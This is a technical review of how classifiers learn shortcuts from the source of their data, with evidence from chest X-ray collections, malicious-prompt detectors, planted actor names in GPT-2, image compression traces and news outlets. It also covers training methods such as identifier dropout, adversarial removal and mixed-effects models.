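An attribute that is easy to recognise isn't always harmful. Matching pacemakers to the diagnosis caused no measurable loss, though so few patients had one that the test could have missed a loss. Jabbour and colleagues got a clearer result with artificial blur, which let them change only the clue and keep the same images. They blurred some images slightly more than others, matching the amount of blur to the diagnosis. This significantly lowered the score when a network could recognise the difference in blur with an AUC of 0.85 or 0.98, and had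 less effect when that AUC was 0.73.

Newer collections have the same problem. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found that a network could tell almost perfectly which of four large public collections an X-ray came from. They also trained seven kinds of network on each collection and tested them on all four. The average AUC was 0.88 on the collection used for training and 0.63 on the others.

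Recognising the collection can't explain this fall, because each network trained on only one. The source was the same for every training image, so it couldn't help to predict the label. The collections differ in their patients, equipment and labelling methods, any of which could lower the score. Individual results were also erratic. ResNet101, trained on the Stanford collection, scored 0.880 on the Spanish one but 0.816 on Stanford's own images. A related network, ResNeXt101, fell from 0.831 to 0.543. The researchers trained each network only once, so the averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

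Hospitals are harder to tell apart when there are more of them. Medical foundation models are networks trained on large amounts of medical data for use in many tasks. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given such models' representations of an X-ray, identified the correct institution out of 37 with 46.6% accuracy and the scanner's manufacturer out of 15 with 85.7% accuracy. For a model trained on data from many hospitals, the scanner may therefore be an easier shortcut than the hospital.

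One check can reveal some of these clues before anyone trains a network on the images. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts pneumonia only from properties of the image file, such as its size, pixel dimensions and compression settings. If this classifier did well, the dataset would contain a shortcut unrelated to the patient's lungs.

### Datasets of harmful prompts

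Companies that run language models often use a classifier to detect prompts meant to make the model misbehave. Researchers usually train these detectors on a mixture of public datasets, which are the clients in this case. The detector doesn't receive the name of the dataset a prompt came from, but it may recognise the dataset from the prompt's format or subject.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. A simple classifier uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether each prompt is malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for the main test, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising that a prompt comes from one of these eleven is enough to label it correctly.

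Ordinary cross-validation, which repeats a random split several times, gave an AUC of 0.996 with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin then trained the detector on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. This *leave-one-dataset-out* test gave an AUC of 0.912. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

Fomin doesn't report an identifier-only baseline, but one can be calculated from each dataset's published size and share of malicious prompts. A classifier that knew only which dataset a prompt came from would have an accuracy of about 90% and an AUC of about 0.97. That is well above the detector's score on new datasets, so even a very high score in ordinary cross-validation is weak evidence that a detector can recognise malicious prompts.

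The datasets are also easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the language model's activations was right for 89.1% of prompts, and for 96.6% when it used *sparse features*. A second network produces these by breaking the activations down into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any prompt. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

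Fomin used these features to look for shortcuts. Let $w_j$ be the weight the detector gives to feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and let $w_j^{(-i)}$ be its weight after training without dataset $i$. The *retention* of the feature is the smallest share of the weight that remains when any one dataset is left out:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets and stays at or above 1.9 when any one of them is left out, its retention is at least 0.95. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, the retention is 0.03, which suggests that the detector used the feature mainly because of that dataset. A negative retention means that the feature changed from evidence of a malicious prompt to evidence of a harmless one, or the reverse.

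Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classes these as shortcuts. Six of the 14 were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like sensible features to anyone who checked only that difference. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the share of features classed as shortcuts rises from 14% at 0.3 to 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7.

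Low retention can also occur without a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of malicious prompt, leaving it out removes the examples the detector needs to learn a valid feature. Weights may also shift between features that carry similar information. When Fomin removed the 14 suspected shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap between the two tests.

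Results for individual datasets suggest that recognising the dataset is only part of the problem. Half the prompts in one dataset are malicious, so a detector that could only recognise the dataset would score no better than 50% on it. The detector scored 94.5% on new prompts from this dataset when its training data included other prompts from the same dataset, and 69.1% when it had trained only on other datasets. It must have learned ways to separate malicious prompts from the rest that work much better within this dataset than elsewhere. On another dataset, where 30% of the prompts are malicious, leaving the dataset out of training lowered the score only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

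The loss for a given dataset also depends on the language model. On one dataset of malicious prompts absent from training, the detector based on Llama caught 98.9% of the prompts, while the one based on the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none. An average over 17 datasets is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector will perform on a new one.

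## Controlled experiments on when a shortcut is learned

In most of the cases so far, researchers didn't control how their clients' data differed. A client with many examples may also have unusually consistent labels or unusually vague text, so it is hard to tell which of these led a model to rely on the client's identity. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by setting each hospital's pneumonia rate. Other researchers have planted artificial shortcuts, whose frequency and reliability they can choose. Most of these experiments don't involve clients, so their results may not fully apply to client metadata.

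### How often a name must accompany a sentiment

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. In each run, they inserted one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones. Most training reviews contained neither name. At test time, they replaced the original actor's name in a review with one of these two names, for example by putting Morgan Freeman into a negative review. The rest of the review stayed the same, so a model that relied on it should rarely have changed its prediction.

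The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost on negative reviews when the name they had seen in positive reviews replaced the original. A negative number is an improvement.

| Share of training reviews with the name | Number of reviews | Morgan Freeman | Meryl Streep | Tom Hanks | Cate Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 2 | −1.3 | −2.1 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.03% | about 7 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 7.2 |
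| 0.1% | about 24 | 15.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| 0.3% | about 72 | 24.1 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 29.6 |
| 1% | about 240 | 81.8 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |

At 1%, the models followed the name almost regardless of the text, and got only 1% to 7% of these reviews right. At 0.1%, two of the names had a large effect and the other two had almost none. Each number comes from a single trained model, so the differences between actors may be partly chance. Two reviews are too few to explain the 5.5 points for Cate Blanchett, so GPT-2 may have associated her name with praise before this training.

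A classifier can learn the shortcut even when a name is an imperfect guide to sentiment. With names in 0.1% of the reviews, Eshuijs and colleagues put each name in reviews of the "wrong" class a fifth of the time, so about 19 of a name's 24 reviews had one sentiment and 5 had the other. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points on average.

They also traced how GPT-2 used the names. Its early layers retrieved information about the name, and a few components in its last layers passed this information to the point where the model predicts the label. When the researchers copied only these signals from a run with a misleading name into a run with a neutral one, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, more than half of the 19.5-point drop caused by the misleading name itself. The model was therefore computing a label from the name alone, before it had processed the whole review.

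A client identifier could work in the same way, and the average client in Zendesk's training set supplied 556 tickets, over twenty times as many examples as a name had at 0.1%. Those tickets are spread over many intents, so a client may be a much less consistent cue than an actor's name, but it can still be stronger evidence for a label that is rare overall. A name that appears with the same label 80% of the time, when half of all reviews are positive, multiplies the odds of that label by 4. If 60% of a shop's tickets are refund requests, compared with 3% of all tickets, knowing the shop multiplies the odds of "refund request" by almost 50.

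### When the shortcut is more reliable than the content

GPT-2 classified only 77% of the reviews correctly even with the original names, partly because the researchers had cut each review to two sentences. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) examines the effect of such noisy content in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives two inputs that are also +1 or −1. The stable feature $Z$ matches the label equally often in every source of data. The shortcut $S$ matches it more often in some sources than in others:

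$$P(Z = Y) = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}, \qquad P(S = Y) = \frac{1+\rho_e}{2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the stable feature and $\rho_e$ is the strength of the shortcut in source $e$. A strength of 1 means the feature always matches the label, 0 means it matches half the time, and a negative value means it matches less than half the time. The two features' errors are independent.

The classifier is a regularised logistic regression. It predicts the sign of $w_Z Z + w_S S$, with weights that minimise

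$$E\big[\log\big(1 + e^{-Y(w_Z Z + w_S S)}\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(w_Z^2 + w_S^2\big).$$

The second term penalises large weights. If the two features agree, the classifier predicts the label they both indicate. If they disagree, the feature with the larger weight decides. Let $\bar\rho_{\text{train}}$ be the average strength of the shortcut over the training sources. Li proves that, for any positive $\lambda$, the shortcut has the larger weight exactly when

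$$\bar\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma.$$

In Li's numerical example, $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\bar\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$. The stable feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90% of the time, so the classifier always follows the shortcut. The table shows results for the same trained classifier on different sources. Li tested 0.70 and −0.30, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Strength of the shortcut in the test source | Learned classifier | Stable feature alone |
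|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (as in training) | 90% | 77.5% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 77.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 77.5% |
| −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

A classifier can therefore learn the shortcut without failing because of it. Whether it learns the shortcut depends only on the training data, but the shortcut causes failure only if it is also weaker than the stable feature in the test source ($\rho_{\text{test}} < \gamma$). If a company happens to hold out clients whose habits resemble those of its training clients, its classifier may pass the test while relying entirely on a shortcut.

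A classifier can also give a shortcut some weight without the shortcut changing any of its predictions. When the stable feature predicts the label perfectly ($\gamma = 1$), the regression still gives a positive weight to a shortcut that correlates with the label, but that weight is smaller than the stable feature's, so the shortcut changes only the classifier's confidence. A positive weight on a client identifier is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

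Li's condition favors the identifier in the toy help desk with clients A and B, where the text rule is right 80% of the time ($\gamma = 0.6$) and the identifier rule 90% ($\rho = 0.8$). But the best rule there scores 96% by using the text of clear tickets and the identifier on vague ones. Li's classifier can't do this because nothing in $Z$ shows when $Z$ is wrong, whereas a ticket's text often shows how clear it is. For real classifiers, it makes more sense to apply the condition to each ticket. A model gains from following the client's habits whenever they are a more reliable guide than the ticket's text, so it may read clear tickets well and still rely on lookup for vague ones.

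The switch doesn't require much data. Suppose a learner picks whichever of the two features makes fewer errors on $n$ training examples. Li shows that this learner picks the shortcut with probability at least $1 - e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$, where $\Delta = \bar\rho_{\text{train}} - \gamma$. In the numerical example, 600 examples are enough to raise this probability above 99%.

### Clients with few examples

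A model has few examples from which to learn a small client's habits, but small clients can still make a test score misleading through *target encoding*. This common method of giving a category to a simple classifier replaces the category with the average label of its examples, so a client with 70% refund requests becomes 0.7. If the average includes test tickets, part of each test ticket's own label leaks into the model's input, and that part is larger when the client has fewer tickets.

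Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of leakage by adding a random category to eight datasets. He compared logistic regressions that used averages over all the labels with others that used averages over only the training labels. Because the category was unrelated to the label, any systematic improvement had to come from the leak.

| Examples per category | Share of the average due to the example's own label | AUC from the average alone (calculated) | Measured rise in AUC |
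|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.88 | 5.87 points |
| 5 | 20% | 0.75 | 2.87 points |
| 10 | 10% | 0.68 | 1.24 points |
| 20 | 5% | 0.63 | 0.84 points |
| 50 | 2% | 0.58 | 0.61 points |

The calculated column assumes two equally common labels and a plain average. With two examples per category, an example labelled 1 has an average of 0.5 or 1 and one labelled 0 has an average of 0 or 0.5, so the average alone ranks most pairs correctly. The measured rises are smaller because Sharma pulled the averages of small categories towards the overall average and the datasets' real features already predicted the label fairly well.

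The leak also inflated scores more where those features were weak. In his main experiment, with about five examples per category and three types of classifier, the AUC rose by 9.79 points on the dataset with the lowest leak-free score (0.703) and by 0.01 points on the one with the highest (0.997). Sharma points out that a score near 1 has little room to rise. But a classifier also gains more from using a leaked clue when its other inputs are poor, as in Li's model.

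This is a faulty test rather than identity lookup, but Zendesk's label lists may have had the same fault, and a table of a company's usual accounts could have it too. The number of examples affects leaks and genuine learning in opposite ways. The standard error of a client's share of refund requests can reach 22 percentage points with five tickets, but only 7 with fifty. Learning a client's habits should therefore help most with large clients, so a metadata gain that is largest for the smallest clients suggests a leak.

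Sharma tested only random splits, but holding out clients wouldn't fix the problem. If the averages still included test labels, a held-out client's average would be computed only from test labels.

### Traces of the camera in a photograph

A photograph's pixels contain faint traces of the camera that took it and of how someone later compressed or resized it. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) studied whether image classifiers use these traces. The classifiers receive only the pixels, so the experiment is closest to cases where a model recognises a client from the content.

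The researchers measured the correlation between metadata and image class with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It would be 0.8 for clients A and B in the toy example. They randomly assigned each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, one of 22 JPEG settings. They then recompressed each image with its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise, which made Cramér's V roughly equal to $p$.

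The next experiment measured how much compression interfered with recognition. A simple method labelled each test image according to the most similar training images. In one condition, only training images of the correct class shared the test image's compression setting, and in the other, only those of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions is the network's sensitivity to compression.

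Sensitivity increased with the correlation. On photographs with their original compression, accuracy hardly changed at weak correlations and fell at strong ones. But accuracy rose on test images that the researchers had compressed in the same pattern as the training images. A random split would have produced only test images of this second kind, so measured accuracy would have risen while the network got worse at recognizing ordinary photographs.

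Stojnić and colleagues found a similar effect with camera settings. They selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, with correlations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 between the camera data and the caption's topic. The network trained on the most correlated set was consistently the most sensitive to the type of camera and the worst at recognising objects. The network trained on the least correlated set was the best at recognising objects and tended to be the least sensitive to the type of camera.

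Natural correlations can be much weaker. Cramér's V between compression and class was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive, but the two versions also differ in size and classes, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. One network trained on the usual version had an overall accuracy of 78.2% and a sensitivity of 2.7 points for compression, 4.2 for resizing and 3.5 for the type of camera.

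Tying every image in some classes to a setting also seemed to affect the network more than tying some images in every class. For a help desk, this suggests that a few labels that nearly always come from one client could encourage lookup more than a moderate correlation across all labels.

The experiment also helps interpret tests of whether a network can recognise a client. All the networks encoded the compression setting in their early layers. This information weakened in the later layers of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept strengthening in a network trained with a strong correlation. Identifying the client from a model's early layers therefore shows only that lookup is possible. Tests on the later layers, which are closer to the prediction, are more informative, though even there the model may not use the information.

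### Swapped identifiers and new ones

A model may do badly on a new client because a familiar clue is missing or because it is reacting to something unfamiliar. Hidayat (2026) separates these effects in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft. He placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds. A network could therefore identify a digit by its shape or by memorising which backgrounds went with it.

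He tested the networks on shuffled backgrounds and on unseen ones. For the shuffled test, he kept the same backgrounds but swapped the sets between digits, so a familiar background usually pointed to the wrong digit. With four backgrounds per digit, a small network scored 37.5% on shuffled backgrounds and 45.7% on unseen ones. An average of eight such networks scored 42.1% and 67.6%. Familiar but misleading backgrounds thus lowered accuracy more than new ones, even though the new ones also changed how the images looked.

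For client metadata, the shuffled test corresponds to giving a known client's ticket the identifier of another known client, and the unseen test to giving it an identifier that never occurred in training. A ticket from a new client differs from both because its text is also new. In the toy example, swapping the identifiers of A and B can give very different results from testing on the new client C.

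| Rule | Accuracy, A and B swapped | Accuracy, new client C | Follow rate after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Text only | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Text where clear, identifier where vague | 64% | 80% | 40% |

The last column, the follow rate, adapts a measure from the thesis, the share of predictions that match the background's label. Here it is the share of tickets on which the rule predicts the swapped-in client's usual label, counting only tickets for which that label is wrong. Even the text rule has a follow rate of 20%, because it sometimes guesses that label by chance. The best rule has a rate of 40%, so a positive rate isn't necessarily a sign of a fault. It is clearer evidence of a fault in the thesis, where the background has no legitimate use.

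Counting only tickets where the two labels differ is important because many clients share the same usual label, and predicting that label after a swap doesn't show whether the model followed the identifier. Hidayat apparently didn't apply this restriction to backgrounds. With eight backgrounds per digit, eight networks averaged 88.4% accuracy and a 16.3% follow rate. These add up to more than 100%, so some of the shuffled backgrounds must have belonged to the correct digit.

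The thesis also shows that the small network relied less on the background when each digit had more backgrounds. With very few per digit, it followed the background almost every time. With eight, its accuracy on shuffled backgrounds was 71.3%, and with 32 or more it was above 91%. Each digit had about 5,400 training images, so the number of images per background fell from about 1,350 with four backgrounds to 680 with eight and 170 with 32. More backgrounds and fewer examples of each both make memorising harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

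Identity lookup should likewise be harder to learn from thousands of small clients than from a few large ones. The exact numbers don't carry over to other models, though. With eight backgrounds, changing the loss from squared error to cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, lowered the small network's accuracy on shuffled backgrounds by 33.1 points. Two larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6%, compared with the small network's 71.3%. Larger networks may memorise more backgrounds, but the evidence is mixed because the largest network did better than the middle one, and some runs of both failed to learn even the original task. Hidayat excluded those runs.

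### When knowing the client should help

Zhu and colleagues' theory addresses the opposite problem, how much a model loses by ignoring the client. They call it *posterior drift* when the best label for the same content differs between sources. Besides the lower bound described earlier, they derive a more general result that compares the best classifier that uses metadata with the best *pooled* classifier, which sees only the content.

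Let $g(x, m)$ be the difference in probability between the two most likely labels, given the content $x$ and the metadata $m$. Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{info}}$ be the error rates of the best pooled and best informed classifiers. Then

$$E\big[g(x,m)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{they disagree}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{info}} \;\le\; P(\text{they disagree}).$$

The informed classifier should therefore score clearly higher than the pooled one when the two often disagree and the informed classifier's label is much more probable in those cases. In the toy example, the best pooled classifier might label every vague ticket "refund". The informed classifier disagrees on the vague tickets from client B, which are 20% of all tickets. On these, "login problem" has a probability of 0.9 and "refund" 0.1, so $g = 0.8$. The lower bound is $0.8 \times 0.2$, or 16 points, which equals the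 difference between their scores of 96% and 80%. The upper bound is 20 points.

If the best classifiers for two sources always agree, metadata can't improve on the best pooled classifier, but it can still help a model that is too simple to represent that classifier. Suppose inputs from one source lie between 0 and 2, with the boundary between two labels at 1, while inputs from the other lie between 4 and 6, with the boundary at 5. A pooled classifier could label both correctly, but not with a single cut-off. If the sources are equally common, the best single cut-off gets a quarter of the examples wrong. A linear classifier that also receives the source as an input can shift its cut-off and get them all right. An improvement from adding metadata may therefore reflect a weakness in the model rather than a difference between clients.

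The image experiment fits this explanation only roughly. Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three styles of image and tested them on a fourth, with and without a description of the style. With the CLIP family of image models, the gain from adding the description fell from 0.4 points for the smallest model to zero for the largest. With DINOv3, the gain was 1.6 points for the small model, 2.7 for the medium one and 0.8 for the large one.

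Their experiment with new product reviewers is better evidence that metadata can help with new clients. The 1.2-point gain in the main experiment could have been chance, but in four further comparisons, with simpler classifiers on top of fixed language models, other reviews by the same person always raised accuracy, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. In the main experiment, accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile also rose, from 55.1% to 56.4%. The comparisons share the same test reviewers, so they aren't independent, but together they make a small real gain more plausible.

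The gain was far larger when the researchers predicted how individual annotators would rate a sentence's sentiment. The metadata described each annotator by twelve attributes, including age, income, politics and region.

| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and profile |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Fixed English model, linear classifier | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Fixed English model, small neural network | 55.1% | 78.5% |
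| Fixed multilingual model, linear classifier | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| Fixed multilingual model, small neural network | 53.9% | 83.4% |

In the linear classifiers, a profile can only shift each rating's score by the same amount for every sentence. This can represent an annotator who is generally positive, and profiles added less than a point to these classifiers. Almost all of the gain required a model that could combine the profile with the sentence. Such a model could learn that certain groups read certain sentences differently, as the theory assumes, but it could also memorise individual annotators.

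Zhu and colleagues' framework is about new sources, but they don't say whether the 878 test annotators were among the 1,481 in the training data. Twelve attributes are probably enough to single out most people. If the annotators were new, 90.5% would be very surprising. On the same sentiment data, Orlikowski and colleagues found that the four attributes they tested didn't help with new annotators. Deng and colleagues found that both kinds of vector they tested lowered accuracy, and they attribute the larger drop to the difficulty of learning group tendencies that apply to unknown people.

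If the annotators were already in the training data, lookup probably explains part of the gain. It may not explain all of it, since BERT with a learned vector for each annotator scored only 64.6% in the same comparison. Running the code control proposed for Zendesk's lists and testing on held-out annotators would help show how much of the gain comes from lookup.

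## Training methods that reduce reliance on client identity

Zendesk's researchers flipped entries in their clients' label lists, and researchers in entity extraction varied the lists and masked the label names. Other methods don't alter the metadata's content but change what a network can learn from a client's identity. These methods come mostly from recommendation, news analysis and medicine, but a help desk could try any of them.

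### Hiding the identifier at random

*Identifier dropout* replaces the client identifier with a shared "unknown client" value in a random fraction of the training examples. The model learns to use an identifier when one is available and to classify without one otherwise. New clients get the "unknown client" value, so one model can serve all clients.

Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen introduced an early form of this for recommendation systems in *DropoutNet* (2017). In their main experiment, the system recommended scientific articles to 5,551 users of CiteULike, a site where people keep libraries of papers. The articles correspond to clients. Each known article has a text and a vector that an older system learned from the list of people who saved it, while a new article has only its text.

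Let $U_u$ be the vector of user $u$, $V_v$ the vector of article $v$ and $\Phi_v$ the article's text. The product $U_u V_v^\top$ is the older system's estimate of how well the article suits the user. Two networks, $f$ and $g$, learn to reproduce this estimate by minimising

$$\big(U_u V_v^\top - f(U_u)\, g(V_v, \Phi_v)^\top\big)^2.$$

The networks can reduce this loss to zero by copying both vectors and ignoring the text, but copying is useless for a new article. Volkovs and colleagues therefore set $V_v$ to zero in a random fraction of the examples, so that $g$ has to use the text.

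The DropoutNet paper measured recall, the share of a user's relevant articles that appeared among the top 100 recommendations. With dropout in half of the examples, DropoutNet scored 0.593 on known articles and 0.636 on new ones. These two scores aren't comparable, because the system chose from 16,980 articles in the first test and 3,396 in the second. The older system scored 0.592 on known articles, and a network that used only the text scored 0.371 on known articles and 0.601 on new ones. Dropout of 10% raised recall on new articles by more than 60% compared with no dropout, and recall on known articles fell by less than 1% until the dropout rate reached 70%.

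On a much larger dataset from a job site, the version that did best on new users and new jobs scored slightly lower than the older system on known ones (0.412 against 0.426).

Later tests are less favourable to DropoutNet. *FilterLLM* (2025) reports one comparison on CiteULike in which DropoutNet had a recall of 0.261 on new articles and 0.182 on known ones, while the text-based method it had beaten on both in 2017 scored 0.227 and 0.288. The paper suggests this may be because dropout methods overlook the difference between vectors learned from behaviour and vectors derived from content. *Privacy Preserving Inference of Personalized Content for Out of Matrix Users* (2025) describes a newer method that beat DropoutNet on anime recommendations for both known and new users.

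Better descriptions don't necessarily help. *Keeping the Index Open* (2026) reports that giving DropoutNet text vectors from a fixed encoder lowered its recall on new items from 0.077 to 0.059, while recall on known items rose slightly. It also notes that the usual test on known items rewards memorising which user liked which item, so a lower score on that test may not mean a model is worse overall.

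The vector in DropoutNet summarises an article's readers, so it carries more information than a bare identifier. *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses real identifiers. It predicts how AI models will rank on a dataset, and learns a vector for each model and each dataset. During training, it randomly replaces these vectors with shared "unknown" ones. The researchers scored the rankings with a version of Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance.

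| Test | ModelLens | ZAP, an earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results for known models and datasets | 0.868 | 0.763 |
| New datasets | 0.745 | 0.253 |
| New models | 0.402 | 0.307 |

ModelLens and ZAP differ in many ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. *MaskedFOP* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, although the input it drops is a face rather than an identifier. The system recognises speakers from their voice and face. Training it without dropout lowered the score on one test with missing faces from 0.976 to 0.893, a drop much larger than the variation between runs.

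### What dropout leaves in place

Clients really do differ, so a model loses information it should use when a method hides or removes identity. Identifier dropout avoids this because the model still receives the identifier for known clients at prediction time. In the toy help desk, an ideal model trained with dropout would score 96% on clients A and B and 80% on the new client C, the same as the best rule.

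Dropout also does little to discourage lookup for known clients. The "unknown" value marks an identifier as missing, so the identifiers that do appear are as reliable as before, whereas random swapping makes them less reliable.

Dropout can encourage another kind of lookup, in which the model infers the client from the rest of the input when the identifier is missing. If every vague ticket from A and B carried the client's email signature, a model that recognised the signature would get 90% of those tickets right instead of half. Cai and colleagues left each AI model's name and description in the input and found that the two carry overlapping information about which model it is. A system without the identifier can therefore still recognise many known models by name.

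### Training the source out of the representation

*Adversarial removal* aims to keep a network from using any part of its input to recognise the client. A second network, the adversary, learns to identify the client from the first network's internal representation of the content. The first network learns to classify the content while making the adversary fail.

*We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) used this method to predict whether a news article leans left, centre or right. The clients are the 73 news outlets that published the dataset's 34,737 articles. AllSides, a site that rates political bias, labelled each article separately, but only 3.1% of the articles had a different label from their outlet. A classifier that recognised the outlet and predicted the outlet's label would therefore be right about 97% of the time.

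The researchers removed author and outlet names from the text, but BERT could still pick the right outlet out of 73 for 80% of articles.

Their test avoids a problem that made Zendesk's results hard to interpret. They measured performance on both known and new outlets with the same 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. The only planned difference was whether the training and validation data included other articles from those outlets. BERT's accuracy was 79.8% when they did and 36.8% when they didn't. Harder test articles can't explain the drop, though the training set was also about 14% smaller in the second case.

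Let $L_y$ be the loss for predicting the leaning and $L_m$ the adversary's loss for predicting the outlet. The adversary minimises $L_m$, while the network that reads the article minimises

$$\sum_i L_y^i - \lambda \sum_i L_m^i.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages the network from encoding the outlet. Baly and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1, and 0.7 worked best.

They compared this with a *triplet loss*, which they used to train the network before teaching it the labels. Each triplet has an anchor article $a$, an article $p$ with the same leaning from a different outlet, and an article $n$ with a different leaning from the same outlet. If $D$ is the distance between two representations and $\epsilon$ is a margin, the loss is

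$$\max\big(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \epsilon,\ 0\big).$$

The loss is zero only when the anchor is closer to $p$ than to $n$ by at least the margin. Training therefore groups articles by leaning rather than by outlet. All three articles cover the same topic, so topic has little influence on the distances.

| Training | LSTM, a smaller network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, known outlets | 66.2% | 79.8% |
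| Plain, new outlets | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial, new outlets | 40.6% | 46.2% |
| Triplet loss, new outlets | 46.4% | 51.4% |

On new outlets, plain training scored below the 41.7% that would come from always giving the most common label in the test set. Both methods helped, and the triplet loss helped more. But each score comes from a single training run, and one outlet makes up 8.3% of the test set, so the 5.2-point difference between the two methods with BERT is smaller than the effect of getting one more outlet right. Baly and colleagues don't report how either method affects accuracy on known outlets, where removing the source should reduce accuracy the most.

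The triplet loss also needs clients whose labels vary. Two articles from the same outlet can have different leanings only if at least one departs from the outlet's usual label, and the dataset has just 1,080 such articles. The researchers drew 35,017 triplets, so they must have used these articles dozens of times each. This would be less of a problem for a help desk, where most clients use many labels.

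Adversarial training can also simply fail, as it did with the network-traffic classifier of Sharma, Saini and Behl.

### Why complete removal would do harm

The objection about legitimate differences is strongest for adversarial removal. Suppose it worked perfectly on the toy help desk, so that the representation of a ticket contained no information about whether A or B had sent it. The model would then have to predict "refund" equally often for both clients, say for a share $r$ of their tickets. The true shares are 90% and 10%, and a client's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its predicted and true shares. The overall error rate is therefore at least

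$$\tfrac12\big(|0.9 - r| + |r - 0.1|\big) \ge 0.4.$$

Accuracy on A and B could not exceed 60%, even if every ticket were clear. The text rule is 80% accurate without using the identifier, but a perfect adversary would eliminate it too, because the rule predicts "refund" for 74% of A's tickets and 26% of B's.

By the same reasoning, removing all information about the outlet from the news articles would limit accuracy on the training outlets to roughly 37%, the share of the most common leaning. The penalty must therefore remove only part of this information, which requires tuning $\lambda$.

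One way to avoid this problem is to also give the adversary the correct label. Features that reveal the client only through the label then don't improve the adversary's predictions, so training doesn't push the main network to remove them. The text rule would give this adversary no extra information about the client, since it treats refund requests from A and B alike. The triplet loss is closer to this version because it never pushes articles with different leanings together. That may be why it did better.

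Subtracting each client's average is a simpler way to remove identity, but it has a similar weakness. *CF-Net* (2026), a system that detects ambivalence in videos, subtracts each speaker's average from the features of their face and voice. This requires no labels from a new speaker, only enough video to compute an average. But if 90% of a shop's tickets are refund requests, its average ticket looks much like a refund request, so subtracting that average would remove some of the evidence for the right answer.

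Baly and colleagues answer the objection by removing the outlet from the article's representation and then adding a description of the outlet separately. To build this description, they averaged the vectors of profile texts from up to 1,000 of each outlet's Twitter followers. A classifier given only these averages scored 62.7% on new outlets. Adding articles encoded by plain BERT raised the score to just 63.1%, while adding articles encoded after triplet training raised it to 72.0%.

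This division of labour is sensible because a new outlet also has followers and the description can transfer, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The classifier that saw only followers gave every article from an outlet the same label, so in effect it made 12 predictions, one per outlet. The further gain of 9.3 points is just slightly more than one outlet contributes to the score.

### Separate parts for shared and client-specific patterns

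A *mixed-effects model* has one set of weights that applies to all clients and a second set that adjusts them for each client. In the linear case, the prediction for an example with features $x$ from client $j$ is

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + x^\top \beta + u_{j,0} + x^\top u_j.$$

All clients share the weights $\beta$, and each client $j$ has its own adjustments $u$. The model assumes that the adjustments follow a normal distribution around zero, so a client with few examples gets only a small adjustment unless its data differ greatly from the rest. This makes it harder for the model to memorise small clients than if it learned separate, unconstrained weights for each client.

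Nguyen, Treacher and Montillo (2023), in *Adversarially-Regularized Mixed Effects Deep Learning (ARMED) Models Improve Interpretability, Performance, and Generalization*, extend the idea to neural networks. ARMED has a shared network with an adversary attached and a second network with weights for each client. It minimises

$$L(y, \hat y_M) + \lambda_F L(y, \hat y_F) - \lambda_g L_{\text{client}} + \lambda_K D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(U)\,\|\,p(U)\big).$$

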